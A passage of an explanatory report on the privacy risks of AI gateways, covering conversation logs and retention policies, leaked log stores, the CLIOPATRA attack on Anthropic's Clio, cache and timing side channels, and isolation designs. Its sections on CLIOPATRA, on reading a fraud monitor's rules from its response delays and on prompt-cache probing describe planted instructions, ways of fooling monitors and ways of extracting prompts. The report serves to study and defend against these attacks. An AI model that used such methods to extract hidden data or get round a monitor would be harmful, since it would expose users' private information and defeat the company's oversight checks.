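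Even then, the comparison identifies a place but not a motive. The person in France who typed the passwords by hand was probably a seller reading their own customers' traffic. The attacker who used keys from two providers on one server was more likely an intruder. Both inferences depend on what people did with the secrets as well as on the canaries.

### Choosing who carries the traffic

Network Security Magazine advises companies to choose specific providers instead of accepting a router's default pool, to avoid reseller marketplaces for sensitive work, and to remove anything that looks like a key before a request leaves their systems. Removing keys would have protected real AWS keys in these thefts. It wouldn't protect a customer's address or complaint, because neither looks like a key, and the company can't replace either one once somebody has copied it.

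Companies could also avoid gateways and send their requests directly to the model companies. This leaves fewer parties that can read or change the text, and is probably the better choice for the most sensitive conversations. But it doesn't protect against a break-in at the company that runs the model. Together AI and Phala held the text because they hosted models, and a customer who sent requests directly to a hosting provider with the same weakness could have lost the same data.

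A large gateway also has some advantages over a customer acting alone. OpenRouter could remove three providers for everyone at once and warn the people affected, and it can now send test prompts to its whole pool. A company with three separate contracts would have to do this itself. But an outside researcher, not OpenRouter, found the thefts, so a customer can't assume a gateway is already checking.

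If the support company bought such a service, it could run a small version of Dragos's test. It would write fake conversations with a different canary in each, send them through every route it permits, and treat any use of a canary as a break-in. If it permitted only two named hosting providers, a leaked canary would have few possible sources. Testing each route in a default pool of dozens of providers would take far more canaries, and the router could still switch providers without notice and send real conversations along an untested route.

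## Logs: the stored copy and the dispute over keeping it

An intruder who copies traffic passing through a gateway gets only the requests sent while they have access. If they find the log, they also get everything the company stored before they arrived. At the support company, an intruder with one afternoon of access could copy all 1.5 million stored conversations.

### What builds up in a log

A few customers type passwords into support chats. If one conversation in 5,000 contains a password, a thief who reads a single conversation will almost certainly find none, but a thief who steals the whole log of 1.5 million conversations will get about 300. The log also lets the thief connect a customer's conversations, such as one that gives a new address and another that mentions a two-week holiday.

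The application resends the conversation so far with every new message, so a log of requests contains many copies of the same text. If a customer pastes a password into the first of ten messages, it can appear in ten records, and deleting only the first record leaves the password in the other nine.

A log that includes tool results also contains material the customer never saw. When the assistant looks up an order to find the delivery date, the order system may also return the customer's phone number, earlier purchases and staff notes. The log stores the whole record, even if the assistant's reply gives only the date.

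The monitor's verdicts are also valuable to a thief, who can search a month of real claims for what the flagged ones have in common instead of testing the fraud rules one claim at a time. If the gateway also records what it sent to the monitor, as LiteLLM can, the rules themselves may be in the log. The verdicts are personal data too, since they list the customers whom the company suspected of fraud, some of them wrongly.

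Storing a conversation is different from reading or summarising it. A thief can steal a backup that nobody has opened, while a safety check can read every message as it passes and store nothing. A summary may stay in a manager's inbox long after the company has deleted the log. A promise to delete conversations after 30 days therefore doesn't limit who reads them before then, and a company that promises its staff can't read them may still keep copies.

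### Logs left open to the internet

Some companies have exposed their logs without any break-in. In January 2025, Wiz found a database belonging to DeepSeek, a Chinese model company, that anyone on the internet could open without a password. It held more than a million log entries, including users' chats and secret keys. DeepSeek closed it after Wiz reported the exposure.

Three months later, Cybernews found an open server belonging to Vyro AI, whose apps include the image generator ImagineArt. The server was exposing 116 gigabytes of the apps' logs in real time. The logs contained users' prompts and their bearer tokens, which an app sends to show that a user has logged in. Anyone who copied a token could have taken over that user's account and read its full chat history.

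The Vyro server held only two to seven days of logs at a time, but search engines that scan the internet for exposed devices had listed it in mid-February 2025, about nine weeks before Cybernews found it on 22 April. Anyone who copied the logs every two days during that period could have collected all nine weeks. Cybernews told Vyro on 22 July and does not say when the server closed or whether anyone misused the data.

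The 2026 case is closer to the support company's position. 302.ai is a commercial gateway to models from many companies. Cybernews' *This AI aggregator leaked nearly 18 million files* reports that 302.ai left a *storage bucket*, a cloud container for files, open to the public. The bucket held 17.6 million files, or 22.72 terabytes. Nearly all of this was images, video and audio, but the bucket also held more than 144,000 chat logs and over 26,000 compressed files of conversation data. Some of the chats contained home addresses and birth dates.

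The logs included conversations from a customer support chatbot belonging to a well-known maker of sex dolls. Its customers had presumably never heard of 302.ai and had no way to know that a second company was storing what they wrote.

Cybernews discovered the open bucket on 2 August 2026, told 302.ai on 11 August and saw that it was closed on 8 September. It doesn't say when the exposure began, and it has no evidence that criminals copied the files. An outside researcher could hardly have found any, because only the bucket's owner or the cloud company can see who downloaded from it, and only if logging was turned on.

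### How Clio summarises conversations

A company can learn a good deal from its log without letting people read it. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, built a monitor called Clio for this purpose. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) presents it as a way to study how people use AI assistants while preserving their privacy. Anthropic compares it to Google Trends, which shows what many people search for without showing any one person's searches.

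Clio doesn't depend on any single safeguard. It processes conversations in stages, each of which should remove some of the private detail that the previous stage left in:

1. A small model reads each conversation and writes down its main features, such as what the user asked for. Its instructions tell it to leave out names, phone numbers and other identifying details.
2. Another model turns each description into a list of numbers, so that descriptions with similar meanings have similar numbers. A standard algorithm then groups the conversations whose numbers are close together.
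3. Clio discards any group that has too few conversations or users, for example fewer than 50 conversations.
4. A larger model reads a sample of descriptions from each remaining group, along with some from other groups for contrast. It writes a short title and a two-sentence summary.
5. A last model grades each summary for privacy from 1 to 5. Clio removes summaries that score 1 or 2.

Clio can also arrange the groups into a hierarchy so people can browse them. At the support company, it might report a group of customers who want refunds for kettles that arrived broken. A manager could act on this without seeing any customer's name, and a complaint that only one person made would not appear.

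In a pilot in spring 2026, according to Anthropic, three outside research institutions ran their own studies through Clio, which is now called Anthropic Insights. They never received the conversations, and Anthropic reviewed the summaries by hand before sharing them. It also published the aggregate data. This wider access makes the protections more important, because an attacker has to see a summary to steal anything through it.

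### CLIOPATRA: planting conversations to expose one person

Clio's minimum group size protects people only if the other members of the group are real users. *CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) tested what happens when an attacker writes nearly all of the group's conversations.

In the attack, the attacker wants to know what disease a certain person mentioned to an AI assistant, and already knows the person's age, gender and one symptom. They write conversations containing those details, which Clio should group with the target's. If the minimum group size is 50, they submit 49. If the target's conversation joins them, the group reaches 50 and Clio summarises it; otherwise, Clio discards the group. A published summary therefore suggests that the group includes the target's conversation, which would be the only one the attacker didn't write.

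The planted conversations also contain instructions for the models that process them. Some are meant to get the planted text through the first stage unchanged, and others are meant to make the summarising model state the disease. The support company's nightly summary is vulnerable to the same kind of attack.

Annamalai and colleagues ran a copy of Clio on their own machines, with models from four families. They mixed 100 invented medical conversations, which were the targets, with 1,000 real ones from a public dataset. A language model that was given the age, gender and symptom, but no summaries, guessed the disease correctly 22% of the time. The table compares this rate with that of a simple text search of the summaries.

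| Models used to run Clio | Correct when the attacker always answers | Targets for which the summary gave an answer | Share of those answers that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 71% | 65% | 98.4% |
| Gemma | 37% | 19% | 100% |
| LLaMA | 37% | 20% | 100% |
| Claude | 34% | 17% | 100% |

The paper's headline figure of 65% comes from Qwen models, which nobody had tuned Clio's instructions for. With Claude models, which Anthropic wrote those instructions for, the summaries revealed the disease for 17 people in 100. The 34% in the same row includes cases where the attacker found nothing and guessed, and it rose to 39% when a language model read the summaries. Seventeen in 100 is still far too many for a system meant to hide individuals, and the attacker could tell which answers to trust.

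In the first stage, the small Claude model left the disease in 49% of its descriptions and the person's gender in 53%. Later stages can't leak a detail that this stage has removed, so better removal would have stopped many of the attacks.

A second test used clearly private information. In each of 100 conversations, an invented user asked a model to build an application and gave it a random 24-character API key. With the Claude models, the attack recovered 56 of the keys. The first stage had left out the other 44, so the attack recovered every key that the first stage kept. But the invented users had asked for the key to appear exactly as written, which real users might not do, and this probably made the first stage more likely to keep it.

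Clio's final stage was meant to catch such leaks. The researchers gave it 163 summaries that revealed a person's disease, and it rejected none. It gave more than half the top grade, on the grounds that they contained no names and that age and gender are common information. Each detail is common by itself, but the attacker already knew the person's age and gender.

#### Whether the attack would work on the real system

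Clio is meant to run on millions of conversations, far more than the test used, and a larger pool makes it harder for planted conversations to be grouped with the target's. With Claude models and an attacker who knew five symptoms, the share of targets exposed fell from 26% among 1,000 conversations to 8% among 10,000 and 2% among 100,000.

A study may also use only a sample of the conversations. Suppose it takes one in 100. The attacker would have to submit about 4,900 conversations to get 49 into the sample, and the target's own conversation would still have only a 1% chance of being there. Inserting extra conversations has a cost, too, because the summarising model reads only some of a large group. If it reads 50, and the attacker has planted *p* conversations, the chance that it reads the target's is

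50 / (*p* + 1)

which comes to about 5% when *p* is 1,000. An attacker who wants to expose one particular person would probably fail. One who is happy to expose anybody could repeat the attack on thousands of people and might succeed with a few.

Annamalai and colleagues reported the problem to Anthropic before publishing. By their account, Anthropic acknowledged the risk, questioned how feasible the attack would be, and said it was exploring better filtering of sensitive details and tighter access limits. Anthropic also commissioned an outside privacy audit during the pilot, and the auditors could not identify any user. Annamalai and colleagues object that the auditors didn't consider an outside researcher, or a researcher's acquaintance, who plants conversations before a study begins. The objection seems fair, since such a person would know the study's topic and timing.

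Checking the summaries by hand would catch the crude version of the attack, but the researchers also built a version whose summaries look like an ordinary request for help with a paper and still name the disease. With Claude models, this second version worked about as often as the crude one.

#### Adding noise to the summaries

*Differential privacy* is a mathematical limit on how much any one record can change what a system publishes. Let D be a log and D′ the same log without one conversation. A system A meets the limit if, for every set S of possible outputs,

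P[A(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × P[A(D′) ∈ S] + δ

and the same holds with D and D′ swapped. Here ε (epsilon) sets the strength of the protection, and δ (delta) is a small allowance for failure. If ε is 0.1 and δ is negligible, including somebody's conversation can raise the probability of any result by at most about 11%. The system achieves this by adding random noise, so an attacker who sees a disease in a summary can't be sure that anyone in the group has it.

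Annamalai and colleagues also attacked URANIA, a system like Clio that has this guarantee. Depending on the models, 15% to 51% of the attacker's confident answers were correct with ε at 25, and 58% to 100% with ε at 50, compared with 100% against Clio. The noise at 25 helped in this test, but both settings are very weak. Even at 25, the formula allows a probability to grow about 72 billion times, which guarantees almost nothing against a better attack.

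Stronger privacy settings make the summaries less useful, and URANIA already missed topics at weak settings. URANIA also protects each conversation separately, so a person with 20 conversations about the same illness gets less protection than the formula implies.

The support company already knows roughly what it wants to measure, so it has an easier option. It could have the monitor give each conversation one label from a fixed list, such as "late refund" or "damaged item", and publish only the totals. OpenAI's study of how people use ChatGPT similarly used fixed labels and reported results that covered at least 100 users. A planted instruction can still distort a total, and a very rare label can still identify one person, but nobody can extract an address from a count. The main drawback is that the company would miss complaints it hadn't thought to list.

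### Misuse that shows only over time

Summaries help a company understand its ordinary customers, but catching a careful attacker is harder because each request may look innocent. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* quotes an example from OpenAI's Aleah Houze. In one conversation, someone asks about weaknesses in a company's software, and in another, the same person asks about remote access or what security tools can detect. A monitor that checks each conversation separately and keeps no record of it can't connect the two.

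Anthropic used this argument in June 2026 to end zero data retention for its strongest models. *Data retention practices for Covered Models* sets out the rule that, from 9 June, Anthropic would keep prompts and replies for 30 days for what it calls Mythos-class models, including Fable 5, even if a business had an agreement that nothing would be kept. The page gives the example of an attacker who sends hundreds of slightly different versions of a forbidden request, hoping one will work.

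Stolen credentials are another reason to keep logs. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* reports that some misuse involved credentials taken from business customers. A single request made with a stolen key looks normal, so the model company has to notice a change in the pattern of requests. Logs could reveal the theft this way, though a thief would also like to copy them.

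Under the June rule, Anthropic's staff could not read the stored conversations by default. A small group of approved reviewers could read one if, for example, an automated system flagged it, and a log they couldn't alter would record each access. Anthropic would delete the text after 30 days unless it had been flagged or the law required a copy. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies* adds that Anthropic could keep flagged material for up to two years.

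Many businesses did not want Anthropic to keep their data. Some would have had to tell their own customers that another company held their data. The ARC Prize Foundation, which tests models on secret puzzles, refused to run its verified tests on Fable 5 because Anthropic would have kept the puzzles. Anthropic wrote in an August risk report that it considered the retention rule essential, though it expected the rule to be unpopular and to put its business at risk.

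The argument for storing some logs is strong, but it doesn't establish how long to keep them. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* (2026) points out that Anthropic never claimed detection needs exactly 30 days. An attacker who knows the limit can wait 31 days between steps. A longer period would catch some of these slower attacks, but it would also leave more for a thief to copy.

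### Moving the log to the customer

OpenAI accepted the same argument about slow attacks but wanted to keep zero data retention. Its *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (19 August 2026) previewed Private Safety Processing, in which either the customer keeps the conversations on its own systems or OpenAI stores them encrypted with keys that the customer controls. OpenAI's software looks for patterns across the conversations. If it finds one, OpenAI learns the type and severity of the activity, but its staff do not see the text.

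Anthropic announced a similar design, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, on 1 September, and gave eligible customers zero data retention on Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 until Safeguards was ready. Metz reports in *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI* that the early version was due for release on 23 November. The customer's cloud company runs Anthropic's software, which makes occasional 15-minute scans of the stored conversations. The customer gets an alert with details of what the scan found, and Anthropic gets an alert but no access to the conversations.

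| | Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (Anthropic) | Private Safety Processing (OpenAI) |
|---|---|---|
| Where the conversations stay | In the customer's cloud account | On the customer's systems, or at OpenAI under the customer's keys |
| How long they stay | 30 days | Not stated in the announcement |
| What the model company receives | An alert without the conversations | The type and severity of the activity |
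| Who investigates | The customer's staff | The customer's staff, who can choose to share material with OpenAI |
| State in late November 2026 | Early version for business customers | In use by a small group of companies |

Neither company requires this of everyone. Engadget's *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use* notes that the 30-day rule doesn't cover Anthropic's latest Opus model. Customers have to turn on each part of Anthropic's system themselves, and consumer accounts at both companies keep their existing terms.

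OpenAI began introducing its system in September and has given no date for a wider release, according to *OpenAI тестирует ИИ с защитой корпоративных запросов прямо во время обработки* (2026). It had also promised a technical white paper that month. 凤凰网's *OpenAI测试“私密推理* (2026), which described the product on 26 November, relied on OpenAI's product page and an announcement by its chief executive, Sam Altman, and did not mention the white paper.

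Altman's announcement was about a companion product called Private Inference, which would use the kind of isolated hardware described in the section on isolation to hide conversations from OpenAI even while its models process them. A small group of customers is testing it.

### What these designs depend on

Both companies emphasise that their employees can't read the conversations, but their software has to decrypt them to search for signs of an attack, so customers have to trust that software. They also have to trust each update, which could make the software copy more than it did before. In *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Sai Deep Tetali, who leads OpenAI's work on private infrastructure, lists software updates, appeals and incident handling among the open problems of such systems.

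The signal that returns to the model company also has to stay narrow. OpenAI learns very little about a bank's business from the label "possible cyberattack, high severity", but it would learn a great deal from one that meant "discusses a takeover of a listed company", even if no employee had read any of the text. The companies choose the labels, and neither has published its criteria. A customer should therefore ask for the full list of labels and for notice before it changes.

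The customer also has to be honest and competent. An alert about an employee misusing the model goes to colleagues who can stop it, but if the company itself is the attacker, the alert tips it off. Anthropic or OpenAI would then have to decide whether to cut off the account based on a category and a severity level, without seeing the evidence. The lack of evidence could also hurt an innocent customer whose security team asks alarming questions as part of its work. The Indian Express's *How OpenAI plans to monitor for AI misuse* notes that OpenAI has said little about how it will handle false alarms, apart from letting customers share material when they appeal.

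An attack spread across several companies' accounts could also be harder to detect. Anthropic argued for retention partly on the grounds that it needed to compare accounts. When each customer's log is stored separately under its own keys, software that scans one log can't use information from the others unless that information is shared. Alerts could share it, but they might never be triggered if the step taken in each account looks innocent.

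Somebody still has to protect the stored copy. Sanchit Vir Gogia, an analyst quoted in CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026), says a system can't detect behaviour over time without retaining something. He says zero data retention shifts the burden of investigation to the customer. The customer also has to secure the log. Anthropic's system can keep it in a storage bucket at Amazon, Google or Microsoft, and 302.ai exposed its customers through a misconfigured bucket of this kind.

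Moving the log out of the model company is probably an improvement for a large bank with its own security staff. One fewer company can lose the data, and a break-in at the model company no longer exposes hundreds of banks at once. A firm with two administrators might be safer leaving the log with the model company, whose staff guard such stores full time.

### When a company can't delete

A promise to delete also has exceptions that the customer doesn't control. OpenAI keeps images that its systems flag as possible child sexual abuse, even under zero data retention, because the law requires it to report them. Some features need storage to work. Arkolith's *OpenAI Keeps Zero Data Retention for Frontier Models* lists uploaded files and saved conversations among the features with separate rules. It adds that outside tools that receive data through OpenAI's service follow their own policies.

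Courts can override a deletion schedule. In 2025, a court hearing a copyright case brought by *The New York Times* ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT conversations that it would normally have deleted, including ones that users had erased. OpenAI said the order did not affect customers with zero data retention, because it had never stored their conversations.

The court later ordered OpenAI to give the other side 20 million ChatGPT conversations, after removing details that identify the users. Producing logs, unlike preserving them, gives a copy to another party's lawyers and experts. Removing names only partly protects users, for the reason CLIOPATRA demonstrated. For example, a conversation about a rare illness in a small town can identify its author to anyone who knows them.

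Neither model company has said whether someone suing it could obtain logs that its customers hold. A court could certainly order the support company to produce its own log in a case about its refunds. A company can't hand over logs it deleted before it had a duty to keep them, so a short retention period protects customers' data from disclosure in lawsuits as well as from theft.

The support company could cut its retention period from 30 days to seven, which would reduce the number of conversations a thief could steal from 1.5 million to 350,000. It would lose some ability to spot fraud that develops over several weeks, but it could keep the dates, amounts and verdicts for longer without the conversation text. It would also have to set the same limit everywhere the gateway sends a copy, because a thief could still steal older conversations from a monitoring service that keeps them for a year.

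## Timing and caches: what leaks without any text

Even if the support company encrypts its traffic, deletes its log on time and keeps secrets out of every reply, an outsider might learn something from how quickly the replies arrive. A *side channel* reveals information through how a system behaves, such as its speed or the size of its messages, rather than through what it writes.

Most of the side channels described here come from two techniques that make AI models feel faster. Servers reuse work from earlier requests, so their speed depends on what other people have sent. They also send each reply in small pieces as the model writes it, and the sizes and timing of those pieces depend on the text.

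### How a cached prompt gives itself away

Before a model writes its first word, it has to process the whole prompt. For each token, it computes a set of numbers that depend only on that token and the ones before it. If two requests begin with the same text, the numbers for that text are the same, so the server can save them from the first request and reuse them for the second. This reuse is called *prompt caching*, and it only covers the text from the first token up to the first difference.

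Suppose an outsider has what may be a leaked copy of a 5,000-token prompt, and uses a model service that shares one cache among all its customers. They first send three random texts of the same length, which nobody can have sent before, and the first words of the replies arrive after 0.91, 0.88 and 0.95 seconds. When they send the suspected copy, the first word arrives after 0.42 seconds, so somebody has probably used that prompt recently.

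The same test could show that an extracted prompt is genuine and not something the model made up. But the outsider gets only one good measurement, because their own request puts the prompt in the cache. A second try would be fast whether or not the prompt is genuine.

Gu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, looked for such sharing at 17 providers in September and October 2024. One account sent prompts of 5,000 random letters, and another sent prompts whose first 95% was identical. The researchers timed 250 of these matching prompts and 250 entirely new ones. They reported caching only if a timing difference that large would occur by chance less than once in 100 million tests.

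Researchers found prompt caching at eight providers. At seven, one customer's prompts sped up the replies to an unrelated customer. OpenAI was among the seven because of its embedding model, which converts text into numbers for searching. Its chat model, like Anthropic's, shared a cache only within each customer's organisation, as both companies' documentation said. After the researchers privately warned the providers, at least five made changes, such as ending the sharing between organisations or correcting their documentation.

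Gu and colleagues could confirm a prompt they already had, but they failed to recover an unknown one word by word. They couldn't reliably detect one extra matching token, and every wrong guess went into the cache and distorted later measurements.

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *I Know What You Asked*, recovered unknown prompts in a laboratory by using the order of the replies instead of the delay. SGLang, an open-source program for running models, first answers whichever waiting request has the longest match in its cache. An attacker who sends several guesses at the next word therefore gets the reply to the right guess before the others.

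The attack succeeded 95% of the time with no prior knowledge of the prompt. It reached 99% when the attacker knew the prompt's template and was trying to recover only the details a user had filled in, though the 99% includes partial recoveries. In one example, 60 requests were enough to learn a user's gender, age, weight and height. The test used one graphics card, a 13-billion-parameter model and simulated users, and the attacker knew the server's scheduling rules. The results are better evidence about a small shared server, such as one that runs monitors for several teams, than about a large commercial service.

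### Gateways that merge their customers' caches

OpenAI and Anthropic keep different customers' caches apart, but a gateway can merge them. The model company identifies a customer by the account behind the provider key, so if a gateway sends all its users' requests with one key, the company treats those users as one customer.

The outsider no longer needs to measure response times either. Model companies charge less for cached tokens, so they report how many tokens of each prompt came from the cache. Sun, Cai and colleagues (2026) used these counts in *KeyPooling* to test five open-source gateways, including LiteLLM. They created two customers on each gateway and connected both to one provider key. The first customer sent a new, long prompt to an OpenAI model, and the second then sent the same text. On all five gateways, OpenAI reported 1,408 cached tokens to the second customer. The same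 happened with Anthropic's models when the request turned caching on. None of the five gateways gives each customer a separate provider key by default.

On OpenRouter, the second customer could detect the first one's prompt in all five tests when both relied on OpenRouter's own provider keys, and in none of five when each customer supplied their own. Sun and colleagues also examined 28 popular models on OpenRouter. They found leaks between accounts on 12 and no leak on one, and the other 15 were inconclusive or untested. If the support company moved to a commercial gateway that used the gateway's own provider keys, it might share a cache with the gateway's other customers.

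A gateway can't always fix this by using more keys. OpenAI separates caches by organisation, so two keys from one organisation still share a cache. Anthropic separates them by workspace and allows 100 workspaces per organisation, so a gateway with 101 customers and one Anthropic organisation has to put at least two customers in the same workspace.

Sun and colleagues also read an unknown text through a live gateway, under very favourable conditions. The text had eight words, each chosen from four known options, giving 65,536 possibilities. Recovering it took 258 requests, including the checks. They estimate that the same method would need 98,370 requests if each word came from a list of 2,048. Two attempts with eight options per word stopped early because one guess got no cache match, even for the part of the text already known. Some services also report cached tokens only in blocks of 128,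 which usually hides the effect of a single correct word. Confirming a known prompt is a demonstrated risk on live services, but reading an unknown one is not yet practical.

The support company runs its own gateway, so only its 40 applications share the cache. A contractor with the virtual key for a small internal tool might be able to check whether the monitor still uses an old list of fraud rules.

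### Caches that match by meaning

Some gateways also store finished answers. A *semantic cache* converts each question into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. If those numbers are close enough to a stored question's, the gateway returns the stored answer without calling a model. "How long do refunds take?" and "When will I get my money back?" can then get the same answer.

A semantic cache can leak private information even without an attacker. "Has the refund for order 5518 gone through?" and the same question about order 5581 are nearly identical by the cache's similarity measure, so the second customer could receive the first one's answer, perhaps including a name and an amount. A very fast reply may also suggest that somebody recently asked something similar. Gu and colleagues didn't test semantic caches, but thought they were likely to have the same timing weakness.

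An attacker can also create a false match deliberately. *From Similarity to Vulnerability* (2026) contrasts semantic caches with cryptographic hashes. Changing one letter of a text completely changes its cryptographic hash, so nobody can craft a match, but a semantic cache has to match questions that are merely similar. The paper's attack automatically searches for text that means something different from a victim's question but has the same key in the cache. Text that worked against one model for comparing meaning also worked against others.

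In that attack, the victim receives an answer the attacker planted, so the attack alters traffic rather than disclosing private data. Disclosure also seems possible, since an attacker whose question matched a victim's earlier one would receive the victim's answer. *LaCache* (2026) notes that switching the cache off stops such attacks but loses all the savings. It reports a design that completely blocked one variant with about the same delay as an unprotected cache. An operator can get much of the benefit more simply by storing only answers that contain nothing personal.

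The support company should probably never take its monitor's verdicts from a semantic cache. A fraudster could get a false claim approved by writing it to match an honest one that was already approved.

### Topics inferred from encrypted replies

Encryption hides a message's content but barely changes its size, which a network observer can see:

encrypted size = original size + *C*

Here *C* is a small constant. When a service streams a reply one token at a time, an observer can therefore see roughly how long each token is.

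In *Whisper Leak*, Microsoft researchers McDonald and Bar Or (2025) tested whether these patterns reveal the topic. They used a language model to write 100 versions of a question about whether money laundering is legal, sent each one 100 times to 28 commercial models, and mixed in 11,716 unrelated questions. They trained classifiers on the sizes and timing alone and tested them on 20 wordings not used in training. On a scale where 100% means perfect separation of the topic from everything else, the classifiers scored above 97% for 17 of the 28 models. The lowest score was 71%.

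McDonald and Bar Or also projected what would happen if only one conversation in 10,000 were about money laundering. For 17 models, they estimated that an observer could catch 5% to 20% of those conversations with no false alarms. That estimate is fragile. If a classifier caught half of the target conversations but wrongly flagged one innocent conversation in 2,300, it would average 0.5 correct alarms and about 4.3 false ones per 10,000 conversations, so only about 10% of its alarms would be right. For four of the models, the projected share of correct alarms drops from 100% to 10.5% when the classifier catches half of the targets, which suggests that a single false alarm in the test caused the drop. McDonald and Bar Or advise a cautious reading, though they also found that more training data improved the attack.

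The researchers began warning providers in June 2025. OpenAI and xAI deployed fixes in August, Mistral in September and Microsoft in October, while some other providers declined or never replied. According to Microsoft's summary, also called *Whisper Leak* (2025), OpenAI and Microsoft add a random amount of meaningless text to each piece of a streamed reply. On Microsoft's service, this lowered the attack's score against one model from 97.5% to 92.9%, and Microsoft no longer considers the attack a practical risk there. That judgment is plausible for rare topics, where a small loss of accuracy produces many false alarms, but a better classifier could recover some of the loss.

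Other patterns come from *speculative decoding*, in which a server guesses several tokens ahead and the model checks them together. More guesses pass when the text is easy to predict, so that text arrives in larger groups. Schneier on Security's *Side-Channel Attacks Against LLMs* (February 2026) reprints the summary of a study in which an observer identified which of 50 known prompts a user had sent. The observer was right at least 75% of the time with all four methods tested, compared with 2% for random guessing. When replies were more random, accuracy fell to 24% for one method but was still 99.6% for another.

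The topic of a conversation with a shop's support assistant is rarely a secret, but it may be the main thing a user wants to hide when they ask a service for medical or legal advice.

### What a monitor's timing could reveal

The cache results apply directly to a monitor's private prompt, because the rules come at the start of every request. The support company sends them 50,000 times a day, so they are almost always in the cache. To confirm that a copy of the rules is accurate, an outsider needs the exact text, access to the same cache, and a prompt that meets the provider's minimum length for caching, often 1,024 tokens. An ordinary customer can't do this, because the gateway always puts the real rules in front of whatever the customer writes.

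Evidence about the monitor's delay is less direct. Carlini and Nasr's *Remote Timing Attacks on Efficient Language Model Inference* (2024) showed that the speed of a model's reply can reveal the topic of a conversation. McDonald and Bar Or describe another study, which estimated the length of a model's output from its total response time and used that length to infer which category the model had chosen. A monitor has the same weakness if it writes "allow" for an honest claim and an 80-word explanation for a suspicious one.

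Suppose a monitor takes 0.3 seconds to clear a claim and 1.5 seconds to flag one. If the company tells the customer that it has refused the claim, the delay reveals nothing new. The delay matters when the verdict is secret, such as when the company sends its usual reply but quietly refers the claim to an investigator. A fraudster who noticed the slower replies could then work out the rules one claim at a time. If the monitor checks only messages that mention refunds, the delay might also reveal that it ran.

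Tests on other models make these attacks on a monitor plausible. Variation in the primary model's speed would make the timing signal harder to detect. A monitor that runs alongside the primary model and finishes first adds no visible delay.

If the monitor runs on another company's machines, the size of its encrypted verdict can also reveal the decision. "Allow" and "block" are both five letters long, so they look the same once encrypted, but "block" followed by a paragraph of reasons is noticeably longer.

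### What the remedies cost

| Remedy | What it hides | Cost and measured effect |
|---|---|---|
| A separate cache for each customer | Whether another customer sent a prompt | 2.3 to 3.1 times the cost of full sharing, in a simulation by Sun and colleagues |
| A shared cache for public text only | The same, for everything after the public text | 1.7% to 2.5% more than full sharing, in the same simulation |
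| Delaying cached replies | The difference in speed, but not the reported token counts | Customers lose the faster replies; the provider still saves computing time |
| Random padding | The length of each streamed piece | Some extra data; one model's score fell from 97.5% to 92.9% |
| Sending five tokens at a time | Fine detail of size and timing | Text appears in bursts; one model's score fell from 98.2% to 94.8%, and most others fell further |
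| Adding dummy messages | Which messages carry real text | Two to three times the traffic; one model's score fell from 98.1% to 93.3% |

Gu and colleagues expected separate caches to keep many of the benefits of sharing, because different users rarely send prompts that begin with the same long text. AI agents have weakened that argument, because a separate cache makes the server process the same agent instructions again for every customer. The public agent instructions in Sun and colleagues' simulation ran from 1,553 to 8,523 tokens.

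A cheaper design lets customers share cached instructions and adds a secret code, different for each customer, just before the first private word. None of the providers measured guarantees that it will separate caches by such a code. A gateway can write the code into the prompt, which adds about 20 tokens, but in one set of local tests this lowered correct results from 100 out of 100 to 79 or 85.

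Sending every reply after the same total time would hide which verdict the monitor reached, but every reply would then take as long as the slowest case. If 2% of claims take 1.5 seconds and the rest take 0.3, the average reply would arrive about 1.2 seconds later. Random delays protect less well, because an attacker can average them out over many attempts.

The company can avoid most of this delay by having the monitor give its verdict first, so the gateway can act on it immediately while the monitor writes its explanation. Padding every verdict to 256 bytes would also hide its size. At 50,000 conversations a day, the padded verdicts would total less than 13 megabytes.

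## Isolation: separating what reads outside text from what holds secrets

The support company's monitor reads strangers' refund claims in the same context as its private rules, so a claim that tricks the monitor can make it reveal them. *Isolation* means arranging a system so that information can't flow from one part to another, even if either part misbehaves. Here it would keep the rules away from whichever model reads the claim. Unlike training or a detector, isolation doesn't depend on that model recognising a planted instruction.

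Lampson (1973) described this problem in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*. A customer runs somebody else's program on private data and wants its answer, but doesn't want the program to pass the data to the program's owner. Lampson noted that a program that leaks data usually leaves no evidence, unlike one that gives wrong answers.

Lampson sorted the ways a program can leak data into three kinds. The program can write to storage that its owner reads later. It can hide data in a legitimate channel, such as the amount on the bill for its services. Or it can use a covert channel, one not intended to carry information, such as how heavily it loads the machine. Restricting the form of the bill reduces that leak to a few bits or tens of bits, but Lampson thought that eliminating it would take much more. A monitor's verdict is like the bill, because the company has to let some output through.

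Two of Lampson's rules apply directly to monitors. A confined program must keep no memory from one call to the next, and any program it calls must be trusted or also confined. If the nightly summarizer has no internet access but passes its summary to an agent that can send email, the summarizer isn't confined.

In 1982, Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer defined a stricter standard, called *noninterference*. Let *x* be what an outsider puts into a system and *s* be a secret it holds. The system meets the standard if

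output(*x*, *s*) = output(*x*, *s*′)

for every *x* and every pair of secrets *s* and *s*′, where the output is everything the outsider can see. A monitor can't meet this standard for its own rules, because its verdict has to depend on them. It can come close for other customers' conversations, which usually have no bearing on the claim in front of it. Isolation can therefore protect the log much more completely than it can protect the rules.

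### Sandboxes and separate prompts

Operators often run AI agents in a *sandbox*, an environment that limits which files and network addresses a program can reach. This is useful, but *KAIROS* (Hempel, Loose et al., 2026) points out that a sandbox only gives an operator a place to stop an agent's actions and doesn't determine which actions to stop. Like Hardy's compiler, an agent that obeys planted text can do harm using only the access it was given. A sandbox wouldn't stop the support company's monitor from quoting its rules in an explanation, because the monitor's job is to write explanations.

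Isolation depends on what information each model call receives and where its output can go. The company could call one model twice with separate prompts, first as a "reader" and then as a "judge", but this achieves little if the judge also receives the whole conversation. Using a different model for each call doesn't isolate them either if they share a context, though two calls to the same model can be properly isolated.

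### One model plans, another reads

In April 2023, Willison proposed the *dual-model pattern*, which he called the Dual LLM pattern. It splits an agent between two models. A *planning model* receives the user's request and selects the actions to take, but never receives text from outsiders. A *quarantined model* reads that text but has no tools.

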